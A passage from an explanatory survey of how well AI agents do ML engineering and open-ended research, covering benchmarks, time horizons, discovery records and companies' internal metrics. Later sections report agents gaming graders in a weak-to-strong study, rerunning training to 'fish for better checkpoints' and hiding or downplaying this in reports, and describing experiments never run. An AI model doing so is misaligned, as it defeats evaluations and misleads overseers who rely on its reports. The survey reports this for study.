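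The ML tasks look somewhat harder than the scientific ones, but they also involve much larger changes. The ML changes average 1,818 lines, while the reference solutions for the scientific tasks add an average of 118. For changes of the same size, scientific software might well be harder. There are also only 36 ML tasks, so a gap of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

Lack of scientific understanding was the most common cause of Claude Opus 5's failures. Of the 58 failures that Xu and colleagues could classify, 24 came from a wrong or incomplete scientific idea, 21 from a repair that didn't cover the whole system, and only 2 from a superficial repair of a symptom. Giving models more scientific background raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 16.5% to 23.1% on a subset of tasks but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 36.3% to 31.9%, apparently because the model sometimes settled too early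 on the explanation it had been given. Either change could be due to chance.

Agents have had even more trouble writing simulations from published papers. When researchers at Peking University had agents reproduce the numerical results of physics papers, none reproduced a paper in full, and the best, Codex with GPT-5.3, scored 34% overall. The agents understood the papers fairly well but made sign errors, replaced difficult equations with textbook versions and assumed that a program was right if it didn't crash. Newer models would presumably do better. One advantage ML researchers have over these physicists is that their field publishes an unusual amount of code with its papers.

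### Tasks that take a person equally long

Comparisons between benchmarks mix up the kind of software with the size of the task. METR's time horizon offers a way to separate them. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human professional, that the model completes half the time. METR fits this curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, p is 50%. On METR's tasks, β is about 0.6, so a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete about 35% of tasks that take a person 200 minutes.

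If ML code were unusually easy to automate, models would have a longer time horizon on ML tasks than on other software. Horizons can differ greatly between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the best models in early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, mathematics contests and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen. However, METR combines ML tasks with other programming in its software suite and reports one horizon for the whole set.

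The best substitute is a set of 17 unusual ML tasks, such as training a model to recognize which of five shapes is hidden in a cloud of points. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need. By their estimates, the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every five months. The benchmark's creator also estimated times for three of the tasks, and his estimates were 3 to 8 times lower. Adjusting for that difference reduces the latest horizon to about 5 to 13 hours, close to what METR finds for its mixed suite.

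On this evidence, ML tasks are neither unusually easy nor unusually hard for their length, but the estimates are too rough to rule out a severalfold difference in either direction. Models also did worse on the higher score targets than we would expect from the estimated times. One likely reason is that models have a much larger advantage over people on tasks that need a lot of routine code than on tasks that need a clever idea, even when both take a person equally long.

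Another approach is to look for properties of tasks that explain why models do better or worse than the tasks' human completion times predict. GPT-5.4 rated METR's tasks on about 25 properties, including how close they were to likely training data, how easily an agent could check its score and whether they were pure software engineering. The ratings explained very little of the performance of four models from late 2025 and early 2026. Of the properties tested, only whether an agent could succeed by combining known approaches was a significant predictor in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on only one of three measures.

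This null result is some evidence against explaining agents' abilities by a short list of properties, as the table of nine kinds of software does. But all of METR's tasks have automatic graders, and most come from a few fields, so they differ much less than real jobs do. The suite is also becoming too easy for such comparisons. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours.

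### Have public discoveries sped up?

Benchmarks can't show whether AI is producing more new results in the world. In August 2026, METR checked public records of discoveries for such an increase, using January 2026 as the point when an effect might start to appear. Agents collected and analyzed the data, so some mistakes probably remain.

Security vulnerabilities showed by far the clearest change. The last column projects each 2026 figure to a full year:

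| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 18 confirmed | 10.9 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 15 | 8.3 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 37 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 26 | 2.5 times |

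The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly. In cURL, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. So part of the increase consists of less important bugs.

Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries. By August, AI had also contributed to three results on open problems that mathematicians had listed in advance, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. METR called these results weak evidence, because solutions to such problems are rare in any period.

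When METR compiled its lists in August, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about the distribution of prime numbers, was still open. AI proved it in November 2026. One proof isn't enough to establish a rate of discovery, but it shows that AI can now solve some of the hardest problems on such lists. METR quotes Anthropic's account as an example of a discovery that seems to have needed no expert prompting. Sumner, who created Bun and is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and let the model make the mathematical choices. Expertise can still play a role in choosing the problem, training the model and checking the result.

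The third group consists of records for making programs or algorithms more efficient. None of the seven series showed a clear acceleration by August:

| Series | What it measures | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Regular records since September 2025, five AI contributions |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
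| Hutter Prize | Compression of 1 GB of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a program that solves planning problems | Annual gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a library of such problems | Largest waves of improvements in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year, none credited to AI |
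| Matrix multiplication | How the work grows with the size of the matrices | Exponent down from 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010, all by people |

AI has set or contributed to records only in the two speedruns, which are the ML entries. ML therefore looks easier for AI than other kinds of optimization, but two examples are very few, and people may have made less effort to use AI on chess programs. A group using Claude Fable later claimed a CIFAR-10 result that would lower the record to 1.83 seconds. The contest hasn't accepted it, and there are doubts about whether it follows the spirit of the rules.

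Progress on nanoGPT was slow from January to August 2025, then became steady. Reported AI contributions account for a fairly small share of the total improvement, though contestants may have used AI without saying so.

### Why vulnerabilities and not training speed?

METR finds it somewhat puzzling that optimization did not accelerate, since several groups had reported that language models could cheaply improve on existing records. It offers four possible explanations.

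Companies may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities than on ML optimization. Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The 14,000 GPU-hours that Prime Intellect's two agents used on the nanoGPT speedrun in the spring would cost about $42,000 at $3 per hour. If spending explains the difference, we don't yet know whether ML optimization is hard for agents, because nobody has tried it on the same scale.

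AI companies may also have kept their improvements secret. Software makers usually disclose vulnerabilities after fixing them so that users will install the update, but a company that finds a faster way to train a model has a strong incentive not to disclose it. If secrecy is the main explanation, public records would not show the acceleration in the area that matters most for AI progress.

Poor data could also hide an acceleration, because missing or badly dated discoveries make a change in pace harder to detect. That seems less likely for nanoGPT, where contestants submit a dated program and other people rerun it.

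The remaining explanation is that some kinds of discovery are harder for language models, either because of the nature of the problem or because companies have trained them less on it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) shows how the nature of the problem could matter. It treats possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but agents can reach only those on the lower branches:

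apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples on the lower branches. People put in effort x_H and pick at a rate r_H, while agents put in effort x_A and pick at a rate r_A. The first term is the apples left on the lower branches, and the second is those left higher up.

Suppose an agent can reach 40% of the apples and picks those ten times as fast as a person would (r_A = 5 and r_H = 0.5 per month). After one month, each, working alone, has picked about 40% of all the apples. After three months, the person has picked 78%, while the agent is still at 40%. If the agent starts only after a person has worked for three months, 22% of the apples remain, and the agent can add only 9 percentage points.

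Skilled people have been improving the nanoGPT speedrun for two years, so few easy gains probably remain. A large program that few people have ever searched for security holes still has most of them, which would explain why agents found so many. The same explanation fits Anthropic's test, in which Claude made unoptimized training code 52 times as fast. The comparison also seems to have a simpler problem, since every new vulnerability counts toward the total but a faster training method counts only if it beats the best one so far.

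The low-hanging fruit model doesn't set a fixed limit on which problems agents can solve, and each new generation may solve harder ones. AI helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which was not an easy problem. But checking a proof or counterexample requires no GPU experiments, and the argument is either valid or not. Researchers may need many noisy runs to be sure that a new training method is better.

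### What companies choose to train on

AI companies employ many people who understand ML code, can write practice tasks for it and would benefit if models wrote it well. Models might therefore be good at ML code because companies trained them extensively on it, and any other kind of software might have become just as easy to automate with the same effort.

This would also affect the evidence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks behind METR's time horizons involve ML engineering and cybersecurity, which AI companies target in training. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in its measures of AI capability may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

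A clean test would give one model equal amounts of practice on ML code and other software, then compare how much it improved on each. The closest available experiments trained models only on ML tasks, but the gains were large. After practice, Wu and colleagues' small model repaired single planted bugs nearly as well as Claude Haiku 5.5, and Yang and colleagues' small model outperformed a much larger one on Kaggle contests. If training on the right tasks can help this much, modestly better performance on ML code than on another kind of software is weak evidence that ML code is inherently easier.

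GPT-6 Astra outperformed human experts at writing kernels, although public examples are scarce. This could mean that a good automatic score matters more than training-data coverage, but AI companies also have a strong reason to train models to write kernels, because faster ones save them a great deal of money. Outsiders don't know how much of this training took place, so they can't tell how much of the success came from the score itself.

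Training priorities can't explain everything, however. No AI company has much need for Erlang, yet two leading models solved every Erlang task they were given, so much of their skill must carry over from other languages and kinds of work. Companies also can't train equally well on everything they want, because the same budget allows more practice on tasks that are inexpensive to repeat and check. An agent can practice on a small web application thousands of times for little money, while one pass through Deng and colleagues' 36 infrastructure tasks takes several hundred GPU-hours.

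The reason models are good at ML code may not matter much for the automation of AI research, since the companies that need this skill also decide which skills to train models for. It matters more to everyone else. An insurer with millions of lines of old code, for example, may have to wait for help because its software is hard to understand and test, or because nobody has yet paid to build the practice tasks.

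## How do agents fare when the research question is open?

AI companies can build practice tasks wherever a program can check the answer. But it is hard for a program to check two important parts of research, deciding which experiment to run and deciding whether to believe the result. Suppose an agent writes flawless code to test a new way of filtering training data on a small model, and the loss falls slightly. A researcher still has to judge whether the comparison was worth making, whether the gain is real and whether it would hold for a model a thousand times larger. In open-ended research, an agent has to choose the method itself, and often the measure of success too.

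Some developers have tested agents on whole projects by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. Sakana's AI Scientist sent three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review is a noisy measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that two committees at NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both judged. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

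### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The agent can't have seen the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other is about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models get worse without warning when new data differ too much from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without access to the right answers.

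Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days through OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as an agent. It had full internet access, $3,000 to spend on running Claude and a separate budget for GPUs. It could get reviews of its drafts from another copy of Claude and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents did essentially all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. The team had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the 12 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did.

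The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The researchers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. One agent also made a minor discovery. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more generally, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

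### Good ideas, dropped too early

The agents usually started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small dataset they had made or picked by hand, and dropped it when the test failed. If such a test detects a real effect 30% of the time, an agent that gives up after one failure will discard 70% of the sound ideas it tests.

The agent studying personality planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when it had tried one of its three methods. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal from inside the model could improve the alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

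Criticism didn't lead the agents to a better approach. In about fifteen rounds of review, the reviewing copy of Claude never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human authors later found most serious, such as hand-picked traits, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a fresh copy of the model that had no record of the failed attempts, but rarely did.

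Kirgis and colleagues think it's possible that models can already recognize bad research, in which case companies could use AI reviews as a score for training. They can't confirm this from these reviews because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right every time.

The agents also lost track of their budgets and instructions. Each left more than half of its $3,000 unspent, although it could check the balance at any time and the instructions encouraged it to use the money. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

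### How much weight can two papers bear?

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs. They brought in collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or became locked into early conclusions.

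Better software around the model might have helped. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. To check, the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Sol did better in one respect, by finding and using a dataset that had changed in the real world. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose properly. It also reported a negative result.

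More time would probably not have made the papers good, since the agents didn't use all the resources they had. Extended reasoning did help. In trial runs without it, Opus 4.8 wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the authors. A stronger model might do better, but the team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic restricts its use for AI research.

The first reports on newer models are also discouraging. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026), five models fell below the target on 25 ML research problems for which they had to devise their own experiments and measures in 12 hours. An AI-written news summary, Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), describes a test in which agents wrote 135 papers on open questions from US national laboratories. GPT-6 Astra did best, but no paper met all of the experts'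 requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check. Several agents described experiments they had never run.

Opus 4.8 was more honest in the shadow evaluations. Its helper agents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. It also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But an agent can report its results truthfully and still do poor research, so dishonesty is not the only obstacle.

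### Rediscovering a recent method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents a more definite goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. The technique had to beat a strong existing method. Human researchers had recently managed this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $9,000 at $3 per hour.

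Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently because Sol copied older methods it knew about. But the technique also slowed each training run, and that extra time could be used to train longer with the old method. The fair comparison is therefore between scores at about the same running time, where the legitimate part of Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

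The rest of the apparent progress came partly from luck. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the best scores, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report. Both agents also presented their techniques as more original than they were. Anyone who delegates research to these agents therefore has to check it closely, which uses up some of the time saved.

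While Owen and Bye were finishing their study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. These models didn't have to invent anything but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO and building on it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and abandoned it. Fable 5 did not match the published score even when given the text of the paper.

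Knowing the method was not enough for a model to match the paper, which complicates the common view that models can already do the coding and lack only ideas. The difficulty may lie in deciding, when a method does badly, whether the idea or the implementation is at fault, rather than in writing a program that runs.

The right decision depends on how much reason there was to trust the idea. Suppose a first implementation has a 40% chance of containing a fault that hides the benefit, and a correct implementation always shows it. If q is the chance that the idea is good before the experiment, its chance after a negative result is

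0.4q / (0.4q + 1 − q)

This comes to 29% for a new idea with q = 50%, so it may be sensible to try something else. It is still 78% for a published method with q = 90%, so the agent should look for the fault in its code. Further negative results from the same faulty code would add almost no evidence. Fable 5.1 seems to have treated a method with published evidence as if it were an untested guess.

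Coding and research judgment are therefore harder to separate than the shadow evaluations suggest. An agent may be able to write all the code for an experiment and still be unable to make a good idea work, because that requires interpreting failures along the way.

### Where agents beat the researchers

Agents have been much more successful on a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak language model to teach a stronger one. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, many of which are wrong, and researchers try to make it perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

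Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and a is its accuracy with the method. If w is 60% and s is 80%, a method that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

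The accuracies are only an example, but the two PGRs come from the study. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their code and findings, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

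The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they started from the researchers' code, worked far more hours in total and could have their answers scored as often as they wanted. Still, the difference in results is very large, and the agents did more than tune the old methods. Some of their successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. When Claude instead wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse than with vague directions, because many ideas that sounded good failed in practice.

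The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Each question in the test had two possible answers, so an agent could find the correct one by changing its answer, submitting everything again and seeing whether the score rose. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. On a coding test, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak teacher. Only strict limits on the number of submissions suppressed such tricks.

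It is less clear how useful the discoveries are elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried a third method, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect the signals they got from the larger model weren't good enough, so the method may not be at fault. But the original experiments used models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and an idea can easily depend on peculiarities of such small models.

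In a follow-up by Anthropic (2026), the agents' work transferred better. A method they had developed to reduce deception in a 2-billion-parameter model also worked on a 9-billion-parameter model, though that is still small. The agents' ideas beat those of experienced researchers, but this compared the agents' best ideas with the average human idea.

### Who picks the better next step?

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment directly. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude, from January to March 2026, for moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal in 51% of the 129 comparisons,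 and that of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in 64%.

Anthropic warns that this is not a fair contest, because it chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. That choice can strongly favor the model. Suppose a researcher gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, a model gets 800 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will be right on 80 of the researcher's 100 mistakes, so it wins 80% of a test of only those decisions. But it will also be wrong on 180 of the 900 decisions that the researcher got right. Following the model on all 1,000 would make 80 decisions better and 180 worse.

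The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models were tested on the same kind of selected moments. With 129 cases, the margin of error on each figure is about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The judge was also a Claude model, so it might favor reasoning that resembles its own. The result fits with models getting better at small decisions within a project, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

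Even a model that chooses worse than a researcher overall could be a useful adviser if it makes different mistakes. Knowing when to follow its advice would be hard, because its false alarms could outnumber its correct warnings, as they can with silent errors.

### Is the score what makes the difference?

Agents came close to solving the weak-to-strong problem, but failed in the shadow evaluations, which had no automatic score. The obvious explanation is that agents can do research when a program scores the results, because they can keep trying until something works, as they can when optimizing training code.

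*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a good test of this explanation. It took five highlighted papers from leading 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring program, which the agent could run at any time. The agent had to find a method that beat the older ones. An agent using GPT-5 did so in only 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the subtasks on average. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable when run in their developers' own agent software.

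InnovationEval also had a fixed measure of success, so three of these four studies provided a score:

| Study | Models | Fixed score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong study | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 97% of the gap recovered, compared with 23% by two researchers |
| ResearchGym | GPT-5 | Yes | Better than the older methods in 1 of 15 runs |
| InnovationEval | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | Yes | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
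| Shadow evaluations | Claude Opus 4.8 | No | Both papers rejected |

A score is evidently not enough for agents to succeed. A better model can't explain the one clear success either, because that success used Opus 4.6, which is older than all the models that failed in InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations.

How quickly and cheaply agents could try ideas may explain part of the difference. In the weak-to-strong study, every training run took less than two hours, and the nine agents could learn from each other's failures. A typical ResearchGym run had one GPU for 12 to 24 hours and $10 to $20 for the language model, around a thousandth of the weak-to-strong study's $18,000 budget. But more time wouldn't necessarily have helped, because ResearchGym's GPT-5 agent stopped improving after about nine hours. It rushed, managed its time badly and relied too much on weak hypotheses, much like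 the agents in the shadow evaluations. InnovationEval's agents had a far larger budget and also failed.

The tasks also set very different standards. The best human result in the weak-to-strong study came from a week of tuning and closed 23% of the gap. InnovationEval compared agents with a published method that already improved on a strong baseline. ResearchGym used papers that conferences had singled out as especially good. In its one successful run on ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent beat the original paper's method, so agents can sometimes produce research of this standard, but not yet reliably.

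The lack of a score doesn't fully explain the failure in the shadow evaluations either. An alarm for falling accuracy can be scored, for example, by the chance that it ranks a harmful change in the data above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent's alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones. The agent could calculate the score, but it also had to choose the test data, and it relied mainly on artificial changes, which made the alarm look better than it was.

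This suggests that a score is most useful when somebody with good judgment has already decided what to measure and on which data. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to cheat on, and they expect the main bottleneck in this kind of research to shift from having ideas to designing such tests. Researchers could check this directly by giving the same agent the same question twice, once with a test chosen by an expert and once without. If the agent did well only with the expert's test, we could be more confident that choosing the measure is the skill it lacks.

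Agents can complete some open-ended jobs without a single score to optimize. With a setup similar to the one in the shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app without help. Building an app involves many choices, but developers know how to do it, and checking whether a button works is much easier than interpreting a failed experiment.

Researchers also disagree about how much judgment agents need. Wen and colleagues question whether choosing promising ideas matters if agents can try a wide variety. The answer depends on how much each experiment costs. Suppose 5 of 100 ideas are good. Testing all 100 would cost $5,000 at $50 per test, but $10 million at $100,000 per test. At the higher price, a researcher who could narrow the list to 20 ideas and keep four of the good ones would save $8 million.

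## What do AI companies see in their own research?

AI companies can watch agents work on real projects rather than on tasks chosen because they make good tests. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how much of their own work AI does. The most impressive figures are counts of code, while those that come closer to measuring progress are smaller and much less certain.

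### Four-fifths of the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was a few percent. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the company's tools fail to recognize some of Claude's code and because other programs generated some of the remaining lines.

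If Claude writes 80% of the code, total output may or may not have increased. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 20 and have Claude write the other 80, which saves a lot of typing but leaves output unchanged. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is also 80%, but output has risen fivefold and the engineer types as much as before.

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, each engineer would still have written 1.6 times as much as they merged in 2024. Yet people at Anthropic now mostly direct and review Claude's work, and one employee had not written any code for about five months. The most likely explanation is that Claude's real share was well above 80%.

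Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Models may use more lines than a person would for the same job, as Claude Fable 5.1 did when it added checks that nobody had requested. Agents also do work that people would have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. No company would have had an engineer spend that long on it, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

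A survey partly avoids this problem. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, for example, developers expected AI to save time, but it slowed them down.

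### Who leads the work?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes that each company track how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how it divides its compute. On the first measure, which covers more than code, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February.

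Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). This is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation. In one case, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The index weights tasks by human working time, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. Claude itself gave some of the ratings and may be too generous or too strict about its own work.

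A measure with a threshold can also jump when little has changed. If Claude went from doing 45% of a typical task to doing 55%, many tasks would cross the threshold at about the same time, and the index would rise much more than the time saved. The index can also stay low while Claude saves a lot of time on tasks it doesn't lead. In March, researchers estimated that they produced four times as much with AI, though Claude had led less than 1% of the work a month earlier. Mythos Preview was stronger than earlier models, which could explain part of the contrast. But if the researchers were even roughly right, most of the benefit at that time came from help with tasks that people still led.

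The gap between 80% and 26% is easier to understand. The 80% figure counts lines written by Claude, even if an engineer planned the change, explained it to Claude in detail and corrected the result three times.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI measures how much its researchers use agents, and it published figures in September and again in November:

| Agent use per researcher per day | September report | November report |
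|---|---|---|
| Running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Value at public prices, median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Value at public prices, 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

Until June, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than the people there worked. By autumn, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

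These figures measure input. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds those eight hours to the running time. The dollar values rise when researchers switch to more expensive models, even if the agents do no more work. These values are also based on OpenAI's public prices, which the company itself doesn't pay, so they don't show its actual costs.

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research output. In August 2026, each researcher who ran experiments ran more of them than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. If a team gets twice as many GPUs and runs twice as many experiments of the same size, the extra hardware may explain the whole increase. But the team may not have been able to keep the new GPUs busy without agents, so the count alone isn't enough to separate the effect of hardware from that of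 agents.

OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed. Another agent reads the records of each task, judges the outcome and estimates how long a person would have needed, so an AI does part of the grading, as in Anthropic's index. OpenAI's September report left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

The November report instead gives the share of tasks that agents completed without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

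OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Such a change can have a large effect on the success rate. For example, an agent that completes 80% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones would have a success rate of 24% if 20% of its tasks were routine. If researchers learned what it is good at and raised the routine share to 50%, its success rate would rise to 45% without any improvement in the agent. That is almost the whole increase that OpenAI observed. Researchers may also have shifted toward harder tasks, since OpenAI has seen them hand over longer and more complex ones during the year. In that case, the agents improved more than the increase in their success rate shows.

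OpenAI asked 101 people who use frontier agents what they would hypothetically give up to have them for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute, which gives a rough idea of how much they value the agents.

If a team with 60% of its staff and agents is as good as the full team without them, each person does 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much with agents as without. Someone who believed that agents quadrupled their output should be willing to give up as much as 75% of the staff to keep them. This calculation assumes that everyone contributes equally. If the remaining 60% could do 70% of the team's work without agents, the multiple falls to 1/0.7, or about 1.4. But people may also be reluctant to trade away their colleagues even in a hypothetical question, which would make their answers understate the gain. The answers come from a different company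 than the estimate of four times, so they don't refute it, but they show how much such estimates depend on the question asked.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind said in October 2026, in the safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon, that AI writes over 75% of its code, close to Anthropic's share. Agents make a far smaller share of pull requests (proposed changes to shared software), although that share rose from 7.5% to 11.9%. The two figures probably differ so much because an engineer can let AI write nearly every line of a change and still put it together and submit it personally.

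Agents also solved about half of an internal set of 74 ML engineering tasks. (Google DeepMind's internal test RE-Bench is different from METR's benchmark of the same name, which compared agents with human experts.) The company did not attribute any faster improvement in its models' capabilities to automation.

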